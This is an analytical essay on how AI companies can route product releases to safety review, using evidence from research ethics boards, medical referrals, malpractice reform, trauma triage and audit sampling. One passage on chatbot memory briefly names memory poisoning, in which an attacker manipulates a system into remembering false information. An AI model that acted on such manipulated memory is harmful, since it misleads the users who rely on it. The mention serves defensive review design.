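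Engineers at AI companies also mostly have to worry about blame from colleagues and managers and about bad publicity, not lawsuits or the loss of federal research money. The people who could be harmed are less likely to complain. Patients have usually sought a doctor's help and research volunteers have usually consented to take part, but someone whom an AI tool ranks low for a hospital appointment may not know that the tool exists. If that person never complains, nobody will blame the engineer for failing to refer the case. Engineers might therefore refer fewer cases than doctors even if they fear blame just as much, and might mainly refer cases involving harms that users can see.

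Research ethics boards review a plan, and researchers have to ask before changing it. AI boards often review a product the company has already built, when changes are expensive and staff have planned the launch. The product can then behave differently after release as customers connect it to other software. Microsoft describes its work as moving from one-time checks towards continuous governance. If other companies do the same, their boards will receive more cases from monitoring and fewer from engineers who choose to refer them.

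A frontier model could also cause far more harm than most individual studies or patient cases. In the threshold model, multiplying the loss by 1,000 lowers the company's threshold from one in 400 to one in 400,000 if the cost of a review stays the same, which would make almost every referral worthwhile. But a full review of a frontier model costs far more than a review of a product feature, and if it costs 1,000 times as much, the threshold returns to one in 400. The lesson from medicine that many defensive referrals do little good may apply to Microsoft's product features, but it is a poor reason to discourage testers from reporting odd results in a frontier model.

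Researchers studying IRBs and medicine have made comparisons that nobody outside the AI companies can make yet. They have followed the same nursing study through 68 hospitals and compared soldiers who couldn't sue with relatives who could. To test AI boards in the same way, an outsider would need several companies to review an identical product and publish their decisions and how long each took.

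## Rules that decide which cases reach the board

An engineer's threshold for referring a case to the board rarely matches the company's, but the company can leave much less to the engineer's judgment by writing rules in advance. Under these rules, some cases go straight to the board, a single reviewer handles others, and the rest go ahead without review.

### Questions of fact

The question "Is this product high risk?" calls for judgement. An engineer who fears blame can answer yes for almost any product, an engineer with a launch next week can answer no, and nobody can show that either was dishonest. A colleague can check the answer to a factual question, such as "Can the product send an email without a person approving that email?", by running the product.

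In the year to June 2026, Microsoft introduced factual intake questions that automatically route generative AI products to requirements. Microsoft says the questions help non-expert staff understand a product's initial risk. It also added quality control to check that each release gets a suitable assessment.

Factual questions discourage defensive answers partly because a false answer is easy to expose. They also let the people who write the routing rule set the threshold, deciding, for example, that an agent that sends emails needs review and a spelling checker doesn't. If the spelling checker later causes trouble, the engineer who answered truthfully can point to the rule, so an engineer with no deadline has less reason to refer everything. An engineer facing a launch would have to lie to skip a referral, because judging the risk to be small is no longer enough.

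The question has to be worded exactly. An engineer working on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could truthfully answer yes or no to "Does it act without approval?", because users can give permission in advance. The only true answer to "Can it ever send or change something without a person approving that particular action?" is yes.

Research rules contain both kinds of question. Under the 2016 rules, as Parker describes them, a study of stored tissue samples was exempt if the researcher recorded nothing that could identify the donors. If the samples came with donors' details, one reviewer could approve the study. If the researcher had to collect new samples by an invasive procedure, the study went to the full board. Two people who know the study should agree on all of these points.

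By contrast, the newer exemption for harmless behavioural experiments applies only if the researcher has no reason to think that subjects will find them offensive or embarrassing, and a cautious reviewer can always imagine a subject who would be embarrassed. The exemption for research in schools depends on whether a study is likely to harm students' learning, and Walch-Patterson reports that commentators said this would be difficult to predict.

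Even good questions cover only the dangers that their writers thought of. For the hypothetical appointment tool, the answers would show that it ranks patients and affects their access to healthcare, but not that it ranks patients lower if they write in poor English. The form therefore needs to let anyone add a concern and escalate the case, regardless of the other answers. Teams can also design around a question, for example by adding a confirmation button that users click without reading.

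Before relying on new screening questions, an AI company could test them on last year's referred products and count how many of those that reviewers changed or stopped would have escaped review. When HHS proposed a decision tool for exempt research in 2015, researchers said they couldn't support it without a chance to review and validate it. The best evidence that rewriting a rule can safely reduce review comes from the VA, where the share of exempt studies more than tripled after the Common Rule changed, with no increase in unapproved research.

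### One reviewer who can approve but not refuse

A single IRB member can approve a study in expedited review but cannot reject it, so the full board mainly reviews doubtful or risky studies.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full-board review takes five members two hours each, or 10 hours in total, while a single reviewer takes 2 hours. If the reviewer passes on a share *s* of the cases, the average case takes

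2 + 10 × *s* hours

If the reviewer refers 15% of cases to the board, the average case takes 3.5 hours instead of 10. Delegation saves time as long as the reviewer refers fewer than 80%.

The reviewer may pass too many cases to the board. Someone who signs an approval alone has much the same incentives as the engineer, because a missed harm is easy to trace back to them, while a needless referral mostly uses other people's time. Marjorie Speers of AAHRPP similarly suggested that reviewers may be less confident deciding alone than in a meeting. Letting the reviewer ask one colleague for a second opinion would spread the responsibility and take about two more hours, compared with 10 for a full meeting.

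A mistaken approval is harder to notice, because the full board reviews every study that a single reviewer is unwilling to approve but doesn't normally review those the reviewer has approved. The rule therefore protects researchers from an overcautious reviewer better than it protects subjects from a careless one. The Common Rule partly makes up for this by requiring boards to keep all members informed of expedited approvals.

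An AI board could likewise let a single reviewer approve products that resemble ones the board has already approved. The reviewer should not belong to the team that wants to launch, since a reviewer with the same deadline as the engineers would have the same reason to approve. The board could also read a short monthly list of these approvals.

### Checking one risk only

Some cases need review for only one concern. Since the 2018 revision of the Common Rule, many surveys and interviews can be exempt even if the researcher records who the participants are and their answers could harm them if disclosed. An IRB member must first check that the study protects participants' privacy and keeps their data confidential, but doesn't have to consider the other approval criteria. Reviewers used to give such studies expedited review because of the identifying details, so this limited review can save them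 work.

It also left them unsure what to do. Walch-Patterson points out that the rule gives little detail about what counts as adequate protection. If a researcher's plan is vague, a reviewer could reasonably ask for more information, move the study up to expedited review, or exempt it if the plan seems to say just enough. A nervous reviewer can therefore choose the heavier review and defend it. A checklist would leave less room for this. It could cover whether someone could re-identify the participants, who else will receive the data, how long the researcher will keep it, how secure it is, and what harm a leak would cause.

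The University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes* shows how an institution can combine these rules. Researchers assess their own studies with a screening tool, then fill in a worksheet for the exemption they think applies. Staff in the compliance office check their choice, and an IRB member gets involved only if the study needs limited review. The new forms cover only the information needed to decide. But researchers still have to wait for a formal letter, and they must submit later changes to the study.

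Limited review is risky if the feature has effects outside the reviewer's subject. Suppose a company lets a chatbot that its board has already approved remember earlier conversations. A reviewer who treated this only as a privacy matter would miss two other dangers. One is memory poisoning, studied by Microsoft's AI Red Team, in which an attacker manipulates a system into remembering false information. The other is emotional entanglement, which remembering a user across conversations can contribute to, so Microsoft's new policy on sensitive interactions covers memory. A board should use limited review only for features it understands well, and should let the reviewer widen the review.

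### Advice before a referral

A family doctor who needs a specialist's opinion on a patient who may not need an appointment can request an electronic consultation, or eConsult. The doctor sends a written question, often with photographs or test results, and the specialist replies in writing with advice, a request for more information or a recommendation for an ordinary referral.

Doctors who use these services say the advice prevents many referrals. *Family Physician–to–Hospital Specialist Electronic Consultation and Access to Hospital Care* (Peeters, Reichel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 72 studies, in which the share of patients who were not referred after a consultation ranged from 18% to 97.5%. These figures exaggerate the benefit because doctors also use the services for patients they would never have referred. In the largest survey in the review, covering 60,474 consultations, doctors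 said the advice had prevented a planned referral in 43% of cases and led to an unplanned one in 2%. In 27%, they had not planned a referral and did not make one.

In *Evaluation of an interdisciplinary electronic consultation service*, a Dutch study, doctors said they would have referred 66.5% of the patients without the service, but only 41.1% were referred over the next six months. That is about 25 fewer referrals per 100 questions, even after counting the 12 or so referrals that doctors had not originally considered.

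Whether this saves specialists' time depends on how long each answer takes. In studies that gave a median, it was between 5 and 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 100 answers take 25 hours, or about one hour for each referral avoided. A similar service would save a lot of time for a safety board that spends six hours on each case, but almost none for a board that spends one hour.

Only two of the 72 studies were randomised trials, and most of the evidence depends on doctors guessing what they would otherwise have done. Liddy, Moroz and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the impact of a multispecialty electronic consultation service*, ran a trial in Ontario that avoids this problem. They invited 12,723 family doctors, of whom 113 took part, and randomly gave 57 of the participants access to the service for a year. Referrals per 100 patients fell by 20% among doctors with access and by 15% among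 the others. The relative difference was 6%, with a confidence interval from 15% fewer referrals to 3% more. They had planned the trial to detect a fall of about a fifth, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

A larger Dutch study also found little change. Peeters, Muris and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a Multi-specialty E-consultation Service on Hospital Referrals*, compared referral trends at 56 practices with national trends between 2015 and 2023. None of the 11 specialties had a clinically meaningful fall in referrals that could be attributed to the service. Internal medicine referrals fell in the region, but not significantly more than in the rest of the country.

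The small effect on total referrals is compatible with what the doctors said, because they sent specialists few eConsults. Internal medicine received 0.25 eConsults a month for every 1,000 patients, compared with 1.13 referrals. If 100 eConsults prevent 25 referrals, the service would have cut internal medicine referrals by only about 5%. Surgery received so few eConsults that the same calculation gives a cut of less than 1%. Even a good advice service would barely shorten a safety board's queue if engineers rarely used it. The company might need to make advice the normal first step for any referral that the routing questions don't already require.

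Microsoft offers some advice of this kind. Its Emerging Technologies programme, begun in 2025, gives early guidance to teams building things that formal policy may not yet cover, such as agents that operate a computer, and its product groups include responsible AI "champions". The number of Sensitive Uses reviews still rose sharply in the year to June 2026, but it might have risen further without the advice.

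A written answer could also replace some defensive referrals. The Dutch service stores each exchange in a shared record, so a doctor who keeps a patient at home can show that they asked. An engineer who mainly wants protection from blame might accept a note from a safety expert saying the product doesn't need review. But the expert then takes on some of the blame and may tell people to refer just to be safe.

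A written record of advice can also discourage people from asking for it. In the Dutch study of individual consultations, doctors followed a specialist's advice to refer in only 56.9% of cases, though some patients may have recovered or refused to go. An engineer who ignored written advice to refer would look very bad after an accident, so engineers with a deadline might decide not to ask. The routing questions should therefore apply to everyone, whether or not they asked for advice.

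### Better referral forms

Reviewers lose time when a referral leaves out what they need to know. Wåhlberg, Valle and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of referral templates on the quality of referrals*, tested a remedy in northern Norway by randomly assigning some of 14 general practices to use templates for four kinds of referral. The template for suspected bowel cancer listed ten items, including weight loss, the results of a physical examination and how strongly the doctor suspected cancer.

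Referrals from practices with the templates scored 18% higher for quality (95% confidence interval 11% to 25%), even though only about half of them came through the electronic address set up for the trial. The score counted how many of the template's items appeared in the letter, so it favoured doctors who used the template. *The effect of referral templates on out-patient quality of care* followed the same 500 patients through the hospital and found no significant improvement in their care (estimated gain 1.8%, interval −1.5% to 5.1%).

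Forms may work better alongside other changes. Bolton Saghdaoui, Lampridou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 publications on referral from primary care in *Interventions to improve referrals from primary care to outpatient specialist services*, and found that decision algorithms and staff training were less effective on their own. Much of the evidence was weak, and more of the full studies scored below 50% for quality than above it. Earlier research they summarise found that sending out guidelines alone didn't work, but that feedback from colleagues cut inappropriate referrals by up to 50%.

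Without such feedback, referrers may not know that their forms are inadequate. In one study that Bolton Saghdaoui and colleagues cite, 69.3% of family doctors thought they usually included all the relevant information, but only 34.8% of specialists said they received what they needed. A safety board could reply to each referral with a sentence on whether the case had needed review and what the form left out.

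### One approval for many cases

A board that keeps receiving nearly identical cases can decide on all of them at once. The FDA does something similar for medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers often want to retrain a device's software on new data, and significant changes normally need a new application. In 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without applying again, but needs new permission for changes outside the plan.

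A plan saves time only if enough changes are made under it. Suppose a safety board and a product team need 40 hours to agree on a plan, an ordinary review takes 6 hours, and checking that a change fits the plan takes half an hour. Each change under the plan saves 5.5 hours, so the plan saves time overall from the eighth change onwards.

Broad consent in research ethics has been less successful. Under the revised Common Rule, patients can consent once to future studies of their stored data or samples, instead of consenting to each study. Institutions that use it have to keep track of everyone who declined. Many reportedly decided that the software and staff training would cost too much, and Walch-Patterson doubts whether broad consent will ever be feasible. Researchers also have easier options, such as having an intermediary remove the identifying details. A class approval won't attract many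 users if complying with it takes more work than the individual reviews it replaces.

Approval by class can also let a product change gradually into something the board never considered. Ten small updates may each stay within the permitted limits but together produce a very different product. The board can reduce this risk by comparing each version with the one it originally approved, rather than with the previous update, and by making the approval expire. A mistake in the plan is more serious than a mistake in one review because it affects every change the plan covers.

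For the appointment tool, a plan could let the engineers retrain the model as long as patients with the same symptoms got similar rankings whether they wrote fluent or poor English. Every retrained version would have to pass that test, and a version that failed would go back to the board.

### How many misses are acceptable

Trauma surgeons have set limits on both kinds of referral error. When a hospital learns that an injured person is on the way, staff decide whether to call the trauma team, a group of specialists who drop their other work. Under-triage means not calling the team for severely injured patients, and over-triage means calling it for people with minor injuries. The American College of Surgeons suggests limits of about 5% for under-triage and up to 50% for over-triage, according to *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems*. Half of the calls can therefore be unnecessary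 if that keeps the number of missed patients low.

A safety board that doesn't state an acceptable miss rate gives staff a reason to refer everything. In the earlier example of 1,000 product changes, referring only the riskiest 100 would send the board an average of 3.8 of the 4.7 harmful ones. That would be enough if the company accepted missing up to 20% of the harmful changes. If it stated no limit, any missed harm could look like someone's failure, and engineers could protect themselves only by referring all 1,000.

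Suppose managers treat a small number of misses as normal, so that referring a change cuts an engineer's blame by 400 units instead of 2,000. In the threshold model, the threshold for an engineer with no deadline then rises from 0.05% to 0.25%, the same as the company's. But an engineer facing a launch would now refer only above 5%, up from 1%. The company therefore also needs factual routing questions, so that engineers under pressure can't use the tolerated miss rate as an excuse not to refer changes.

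Emergency doctors said they would have admitted fewer chest pain patients if there had been an agreed miss rate, which supports the idea that stating a rate changes decisions. An agreed rate may still not reassure an engineer whose own case is the one missed. Companies may also hesitate to publish a rate, because saying they accept missing 5% of dangerous products would bring bad publicity. In trauma care, a professional body suggested the figures, so no single hospital had to defend them. AI companies could ask an outside body to do the same.

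Staff may not meet a stated limit. In Norway in 2023, 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients (24%) didn't get a trauma team, according to *The Norwegian national trauma registry*. Its comparison between hospitals includes only those that systematically searched for patients they had missed, because a hospital that doesn't search will appear to have missed very few.

Staff often miss cases that meet the criteria. *Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway* reports that under-triage in Tromsø fell from 32% in 2006 to 15% across 2018 and 2023. But 63% of the patients staff still missed met at least one of the written national criteria for calling the team. Most had been hurt in low-energy falls, which look less alarming than a car crash. Engineers might similarly refer a dramatic product, such as a robot, and overlook a dull one that sorts appointments. Software that applies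 the criteria could catch some of these cases.

A miss rate also means little unless the board says what it is a share of. *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients* explains that the American College of Surgeons divides the number of missed patients by everyone who didn't get the highest level of response, while Swedish guidelines divide it by everyone who was severely injured. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 trauma patients are severely injured, and the team treats 180 patients, including 90 of those 100, so it misses 10. The under-triage rate is 10 out of 820, or 1.2%, by the American method, well within the 5% limit, but 10 out of 100, or 10%, by the Swedish method, twice the limit. The over-triage rate is 50% in both cases.

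Such differences explain part of the gap between the published limit and the rates hospitals report. The same study, using the Swedish method, found 98% under-triage at a Stockholm hospital. The Swedish method is more useful for a safety board because most product changes are harmless, so dividing by every change that nobody referred would make almost any board look good.

The board would also need separate limits on the share of cases it misses for different kinds of harm. Missing 20% of the products that send embarrassing emails may be tolerable, but missing 20% of those that could injure someone is not. Many products that needed review will do no harm, so outcomes alone can't show whether the board is meeting its limits. Somebody has to examine a sample of the cases that nobody referred.

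### Sorting six releases

Suppose a company sorts its releases with three questions. They cover how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how new the product is:

- Does it influence decisions about someone's health, income or legal rights?
- Can it do something that nobody can undo within a day?
- Does it have an ability or purpose that the board has never reviewed?

A release with no "yes" answers needs no review. A release with one "yes" goes to a single reviewer, and a release with two or three goes to the full board. The six releases below are hypothetical.

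| Release | Severe | Irreversible | New | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that drafts meeting notes for the user to edit | No | No | No | No review |
| Spelling checker with a slightly updated model | No | No | No | No review |
| Photo app that permanently deletes duplicates | No | Yes | No | Single reviewer |
| Retrained appointment tool, with a nurse checking every low ranking the same day | Yes | No | No | Single reviewer |
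| Office agent that emails customers without asking | No | Yes | Yes | Full board |
| First version of the appointment tool, with no nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full board |

At the earlier figures of 10 hours for a full-board review and 2 for a single reviewer, the six releases take 24 hours to review, compared with 60 if they all went to the board.

The first version of the appointment tool reaches the board even if none of its engineers has noticed that it ranks patients lower for poor English. They can't avoid review by relabelling it as a scheduling aid, because it still influences who gets care first. The photo app's team can avoid review only by making the app safer. If the app kept deleted photos for 30 days, the answer to every question would be "no".

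Counting the answers equally is crude. It gives the retrained appointment tool only one reviewer, although retraining could bring back the bias against patients who write in poor English. The board could deal with this through the change plan described above, or by requiring full review whenever an error could kill someone before anyone noticed. Frontier models should go to the board whatever the answers.

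Staff could also disagree on some answers. An engineer might say that the office agent isn't new, because the board has already approved a version that asks before sending. The company could have two people sort the same releases separately, then rewrite any question they answer differently. For the office agent, asking "Can it do anything without permission that the approved version couldn't?" would settle the disagreement.

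## Protecting good-faith decisions and auditing unreferred cases

Routing rules work only if staff can still rely on them after something has gone wrong. Suppose an engineer answers every routing question truthfully, the product ships without review under the rules, and it then hurts someone. If the company disciplines the engineer, colleagues who hear about it will refer every product from then on, whatever their answers to the routing questions.

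American states have spent decades trying to make doctors less defensive by reducing the threat of lawsuits. Many of these reforms barely changed what doctors did, and the reasons are relevant to any company that wants to reassure its engineers.

### Making doctors harder to sue

Texas in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina in 2005, gave emergency doctors unusually strong protection from malpractice suits. In most states, a patient who sues must show that the doctor failed to take reasonable care. These laws instead required the patient to prove that the doctor consciously disregarded the need for reasonable care, knowing that serious injury was likely. RAND's *Making It More Difficult to Sue Physicians for Malpractice May Not Reduce 'Defensive Medicine'* (2014) quotes a description of the laws as providing "virtual immunity".

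Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care*, examined 3.8 million Medicare patient records from 1,166 emergency departments between 1997 and 2011. They compared changes in each of the three states with changes over the same years in neighbouring states that kept the ordinary standard. Doctors ordered as many CT and MRI scans and admitted as many patients as before. Charges per visit fell only in Georgia, by 3.6% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 6.2%).

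That was one fall in nine comparisons (three states and three outcomes). If the laws had no effect, nine independent comparisons would produce at least one significant fall about 20% of the time, so the Georgia result may be due to chance.

Caps on damages for pain and suffering are a more common reform. Texas set its cap at $250,000 in 2003, and one surgical practice's risk of a lawsuit there fell to a fifth of its earlier level, according to *Tort Reform Is Associated with Significant Increases in Texas Physicians*. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on caps and other reforms. They conclude that caps generally reduce both claims against doctors and some kinds of care, including heart procedures and antibiotic prescriptions.

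The evidence on diagnostic tests, which are closer to a referral, is mixed. Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black found in *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* that doctors ordered more of the main scans after states adopted caps in the 2000s. They suggest that doctors who feel safer may accept more uncertainty about treatment, which can make care cheaper or more expensive. Doctors may also have ordered scans for riskier patients whom they would once have avoided. If engineers reacted the same way, a company that reduced blame would see fewer defensive referrals but more referrals of ambitious products that teams used to drop.

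### Why protected doctors stayed afraid

Doctors' fear of lawsuits doesn't closely follow their legal risk. Carrier, Reschovsky and colleagues (2010) surveyed doctors across the United States for *Physicians' Fears of Malpractice Lawsuits are Not Assuaged by Tort Reforms* and compared their worries with insurance premiums and state laws. Doctors worried a great deal even in states where the measured risk was low, and only slightly less in states that had passed common reforms. Carrier and colleagues compare this to the way people overestimate other dreaded risks. However, Insurance Journal (2010) reports that doctors worried significantly less in states with caps on total damages.

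Most reforms also protect doctors from only part of what they fear. A cap limits the payment, which an insurer usually makes anyway. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite figures showing that 31% of doctors have been sued and more than 70% of suits end without a payment. A cap does not reduce the stress of those suits, and the accused Florida doctors reacted as strongly to dropped claims as to paid ones.

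Partial protection can fail even if people judge their risk correctly. *Does Malpractice Liability Promote Patient Safety?* raises the possibility that people respond in much the same way to any legal risk above some level. The threshold model produces this pattern. In the earlier company example, 900 of 1,000 product changes had a 0.1% chance of serious harm, and the engineer with no deadline referred all of them because referring removed 2,000 units of blame.

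| Blame that referring removes | Engineer's threshold | Changes referred out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 1,000 |
| 1,200 | 0.083% | 1,000 |
| 800 | 0.125% | 100 |

Reducing the blame by 40% has no effect on referrals, but reducing it by 60% removes 900 of them. A company that tried the smaller reduction might wrongly conclude that its engineers weren't afraid of blame.

Habit is another explanation. Waxman thinks extra scans and admissions may remain the "path of least resistance" in an emergency department even when the legal risk falls. Lorenc and colleagues argue that reforms aimed only at lawsuits may have limited effect if culture and regulation stay the same. An engineer may refer a product because the launch checklist has always had a box for it, in which case the company would have to change the checklist as well as the penalty.

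### Protecting doctors who follow guidelines

A safe harbour protects a person from penalty if they followed a stated procedure in good faith. Maine tried one for doctors in the 1990s. More than 400 doctors joined, and 19 guidelines in four specialties became state regulations. Under one, emergency doctors could skip neck X-rays for people hurt in car crashes if the patient was conscious and had no neck pain or signs of nerve damage. A doctor who had followed a guideline could use it as a defence in court, and a patient's lawyer could not use it against a doctor who hadn't.

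No doctor used the defence in court in eight years. The guidelines probably applied to only 1% or 2% of malpractice cases. Defence lawyers also disliked them, because the law was untested and a jury might prefer a thoughtful doctor to one who followed a checklist. GAO's *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) could not establish whether doctors had become less defensive, partly because the state's main insurer kept its claims in six incompatible systems. The law could still have affected doctors' decisions without being used in court, but nobody measured such an effect.

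Later research suggests that broader guidelines would not have helped much. *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014) describes a review of 266 closed malpractice claims in Oregon from 2002 to 2009, which found that a safe harbour would have changed the result in the doctor's favour in only 1% of them. In a simulation reported in *Medical Liability* (2017), no guideline applied in 85% of claims, and doctors usually won anyway when one did. Katz also cites survey evidence that doctors don't trust guidelines to protect them legally.

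### Admitting mistakes to patients

Some hospitals have tried to prevent lawsuits through communication-and-resolution programmes, in which they tell patients what went wrong, apologise, and offer compensation if the hospital's care was at fault. Several states have also passed apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court.

Mello and Kachalia (2016), in *Medical Malpractice*, found very little evidence on these programmes, apology laws and safe harbours, but thought the ideas deserved further trials. A later review, *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, found 18 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims, five of which tested such programmes. Fourteen of the 18 compared results before and after a change without a control group, so they can't show whether claims would have fallen anyway.

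Openness about mistakes may also depend less on the law than reformers hope. *Liability and the Health Care Bill* cites research finding that doctors report errors no more often in countries with far less litigation than the United States. An AI company that promises not to punish mistakes should therefore not assume that staff will report them.

### A safe harbour for AI staff

An AI company could protect staff who answer the routing questions truthfully and briefly record their reason for any answer that isn't obvious. If the product still causes harm, the company would not dismiss or demote them, cut their pay or mention the incident in a performance review. An engineer might write, "Deleted photos stay recoverable for 30 days; I restored 20 of them today." If a later fault permanently erased someone's photos, investigators would check whether that answer was true when the engineer gave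 it.

The company needs to keep the questions and rules as they stood on the day of each decision. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a similar system for AI agents that ask permission to act, for example to release software or send data outside the company. The system stores the reasons for each decision, the evidence and the version of the rules in force. An auditor can rerun an old request under the old rules, so a rule written after an accident can't make an earlier decision look careless. The records are also chained together so that the company can detect any later alteration, provided it keeps a copy of the latest link somewhere safe.

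An AI company's safe harbour would cover every release that goes through the routing questions, whereas Maine's covered few cases. The company also sets its own penalties, so the protection wouldn't depend on a lawyer choosing to use an untested defence. But the company can't protect anyone from a court, a regulator or a newspaper, and executives may still want someone to blame after a serious accident. Staff will probably believe the promise not to penalise good-faith decisions only after they have seen the company keep it. Medical Economics' *Malpractice liability caps don't reduce defensive medicine, study says* reports a suggestion that changing doctors' perceptions of legal risk may work better than changing the law. A company could apply this by telling all staff about each incident in which a good-faith decision was followed by harm and nobody lost anything by it.

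The protection should not cover someone who:

- gave a false answer, or gave an answer without making an easy check
- knew of a danger that the questions didn't ask about and left it out
- split or relabelled a release to change the answers
- learned after release that an answer had become wrong and told nobody
- pressed a colleague to do any of these things

Engineers should stay protected when they make an honest mistake about a difficult question, because otherwise an engineer who was slightly unsure of an answer would refer the product to be safe. The protection should not cover failing to report a known danger, so that an engineer with a launch next week still has a personal reason to mention the appointment tool's problem with poor English.

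The safe harbour would protect individual staff but not the company, which would still owe compensation to anyone its product injured. If the company were protected too, it would have less reason to pay for reviews.

### Does less liability mean less care?

The main objection to any safe harbour is that fear makes people careful. If doctors take less care with patients when they face fewer lawsuits, engineers with a safe harbour may take less care with products.

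*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether patients do better where doctors face more legal risk. Most found no association.

| Outcome | Studies | No association | Limited evidence, or an association in some analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Results of childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
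| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

These counts may understate the effect of liability. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, notes that the review pooled subtle legal changes with measures such as claims and premiums, which could bias the findings towards no effect. Doctors who don't notice a small change in the law can't respond to it. The studies of stronger protection are therefore more informative, and the military hospitals, where some patients could not sue at all, showed no measurable harm.

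Zabinski and Black provide the best evidence for the objection. They compared five states that adopted damage caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 states that had none during the period. Preventable injuries in hospital rose by 10% to 15% in the states with caps, according to Nora Freeman Engstrom's Jotwell review of an early version of the paper. The increase was gradual, so studies that looked only at the first few years could have missed it. Deaths did not clearly rise. The published version, *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), also links caps to more preventable injuries.

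Engstrom was surprised by the result because doctors bear so little of the cost of their mistakes. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and a doctor's insurance premium rarely depends on the doctor's own record. Zabinski and Black identified injuries from billing records, which miss many injuries, and they accept that some other change in health care could have caused the increase.

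Other studies point the other way. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found that care may improve when legal standards for doctors rise, but found no sign that it gets worse when those standards fall or damages are capped. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe a study in which doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics after damages were capped, with no detectable rise in hospital admissions that antibiotics would have prevented.

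The medical evidence suggests that moderate protection does little harm, but less serious mistakes could slowly increase. Engineers may be more at risk of this than doctors. A doctor who is safe from lawsuits still sees the patient and answers to a licensing board, while an engineer may never meet anyone the product affects. A company that gives its staff a safe harbour therefore needs another way to find careless and dishonest decisions.

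### Auditing the cases that nobody referred

An auditor can check a random sample of unreferred releases without waiting for harm. Suppose a company makes 2,000 such releases in a year and audits 150. For each audited release, the auditor runs the product, checks its answers and decides whether it should have gone to a reviewer.

Audits can deter false answers better than blame for accidents does. In the threshold model, the engineer expects to lose 10 units from blame by not referring a launch and 20 by referring it, so the engineer doesn't refer it. If the company instead imposes a penalty of 2,000 for a false answer that an auditor finds, the engineer expects to lose 150 by answering falsely, because the chance of an audit is 7.5%. Even if auditors spotted only one false answer in five, the expected loss would be 30, which is still more than the 20 lost by referring. An engineer who answers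 truthfully faces no penalty, however the product turns out.

An audit also measures how well the rules work. Suppose the auditors find no misclassified case among the 150. The true error rate could still be above zero, and the question is how high it could be without the sample revealing it. If a share *p* of unreferred cases were misclassified, the chance of finding none in 150 would be

(1 − p)¹⁵⁰

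At an error rate of 2%, the chance that a sample of 150 contains no errors is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or just under 5%. A higher rate would have produced at least one error in the sample more than 95% of the time, so the 95% upper bound is about 2%. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the size of a sample with no errors, gives nearly the same answer. Because the sample came from a fixed total of 2,000, the exact bound is slightly lower, at 38 cases, or 1.9%.

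A bound of 38 misclassified cases is reassuring if they are spelling checkers that needed ten minutes of review, but we can learn very little from it about the few cases that could injure someone.

| Dangerous cases among the 2,000 | Chance that the 150 include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 38 | 95% |

If two dangerous products went out without review, the audit would most likely miss both. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the company would have to audit about 1,550 of the 2,000 cases, which would defeat the purpose of the routing rules.

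The company can improve its chances by auditing more heavily where danger is more likely. Suppose 200 of the unreferred releases handle health or financial data, or came close to a "yes" on one of the routing questions. The auditors could check 100 of these and 50 of the other 1,800. If both dangerous products are among the 200, the chance of finding at least one rises from 14% to 75%. If both are among the 1,800, it falls to about 5%, and the upper bound on the error rate for that group rises to about 6%. Auditors should still check some ordinary-looking releases, because dangers missed by the routing questions are most likely to be there.

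The 2% bound also assumes that auditors recognise every misclassified case in the sample. Such cases are rare, and radiologists looking for rare cancers missed 30% of those added to their usual work. The company could test its auditors by mixing in cases with known faults, much as GAO tested ethics boards by sending them an invented medical device. If the auditors found 8 of 10 planted cases, their detection rate would be about 80% and the bound would rise from 2% to 2.5%. Ten planted cases give only a rough estimate, so the company would have to add more each year.

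Auditors should not know whether a product has caused complaints, because hindsight would affect their judgement. They should also separate two kinds of error. If the engineer gave a false answer, the company needs to talk to the engineer. If every answer was true but the product was still dangerous, the company needs to rewrite the questions, and the engineer keeps the protection.

The arithmetic applies only if the sample comes from the company's real releases. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested their system on 150 invented cases that two people had labelled independently, and it never allowed an action that the people would have stopped or reviewed. It could have made that mistake in only 70 of the cases, because the people would have allowed the action in the other 80. The rule of three therefore gives a bound of about 4% for those 70 cases, rather than the 2% it would give for all 150,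 and the bound holds only for cases like the invented ones.

### Feedback and referral rates

In the same test, the system also sent 30 of the 80 harmless actions to a person for review, an error that an audit of unreferred cases can't detect. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report both error rates because otherwise a system could look safe by sending everything to a person. A company should track both rates for its staff too, which requires reviewers to record whether each referred case needed review.

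The board should send each referrer a short reply with its answer. The reply can also name the routing question that should have settled the case. If the board found nothing wrong but the referrer had good reason to send the case, the board should tell them the referral was reasonable. An engineer who hears only "no problem found" may conclude that referring is pointless.

People who refer too few cases also need feedback, but they get no replies on the cases they don't send, so auditors have to provide it. When auditors find a misclassified release, they can tell the team which answer was wrong and tell other teams about the mistake without naming anyone. They should also tell teams when an audit was clean, because this gives nervous engineers some evidence that they were right not to refer a case.

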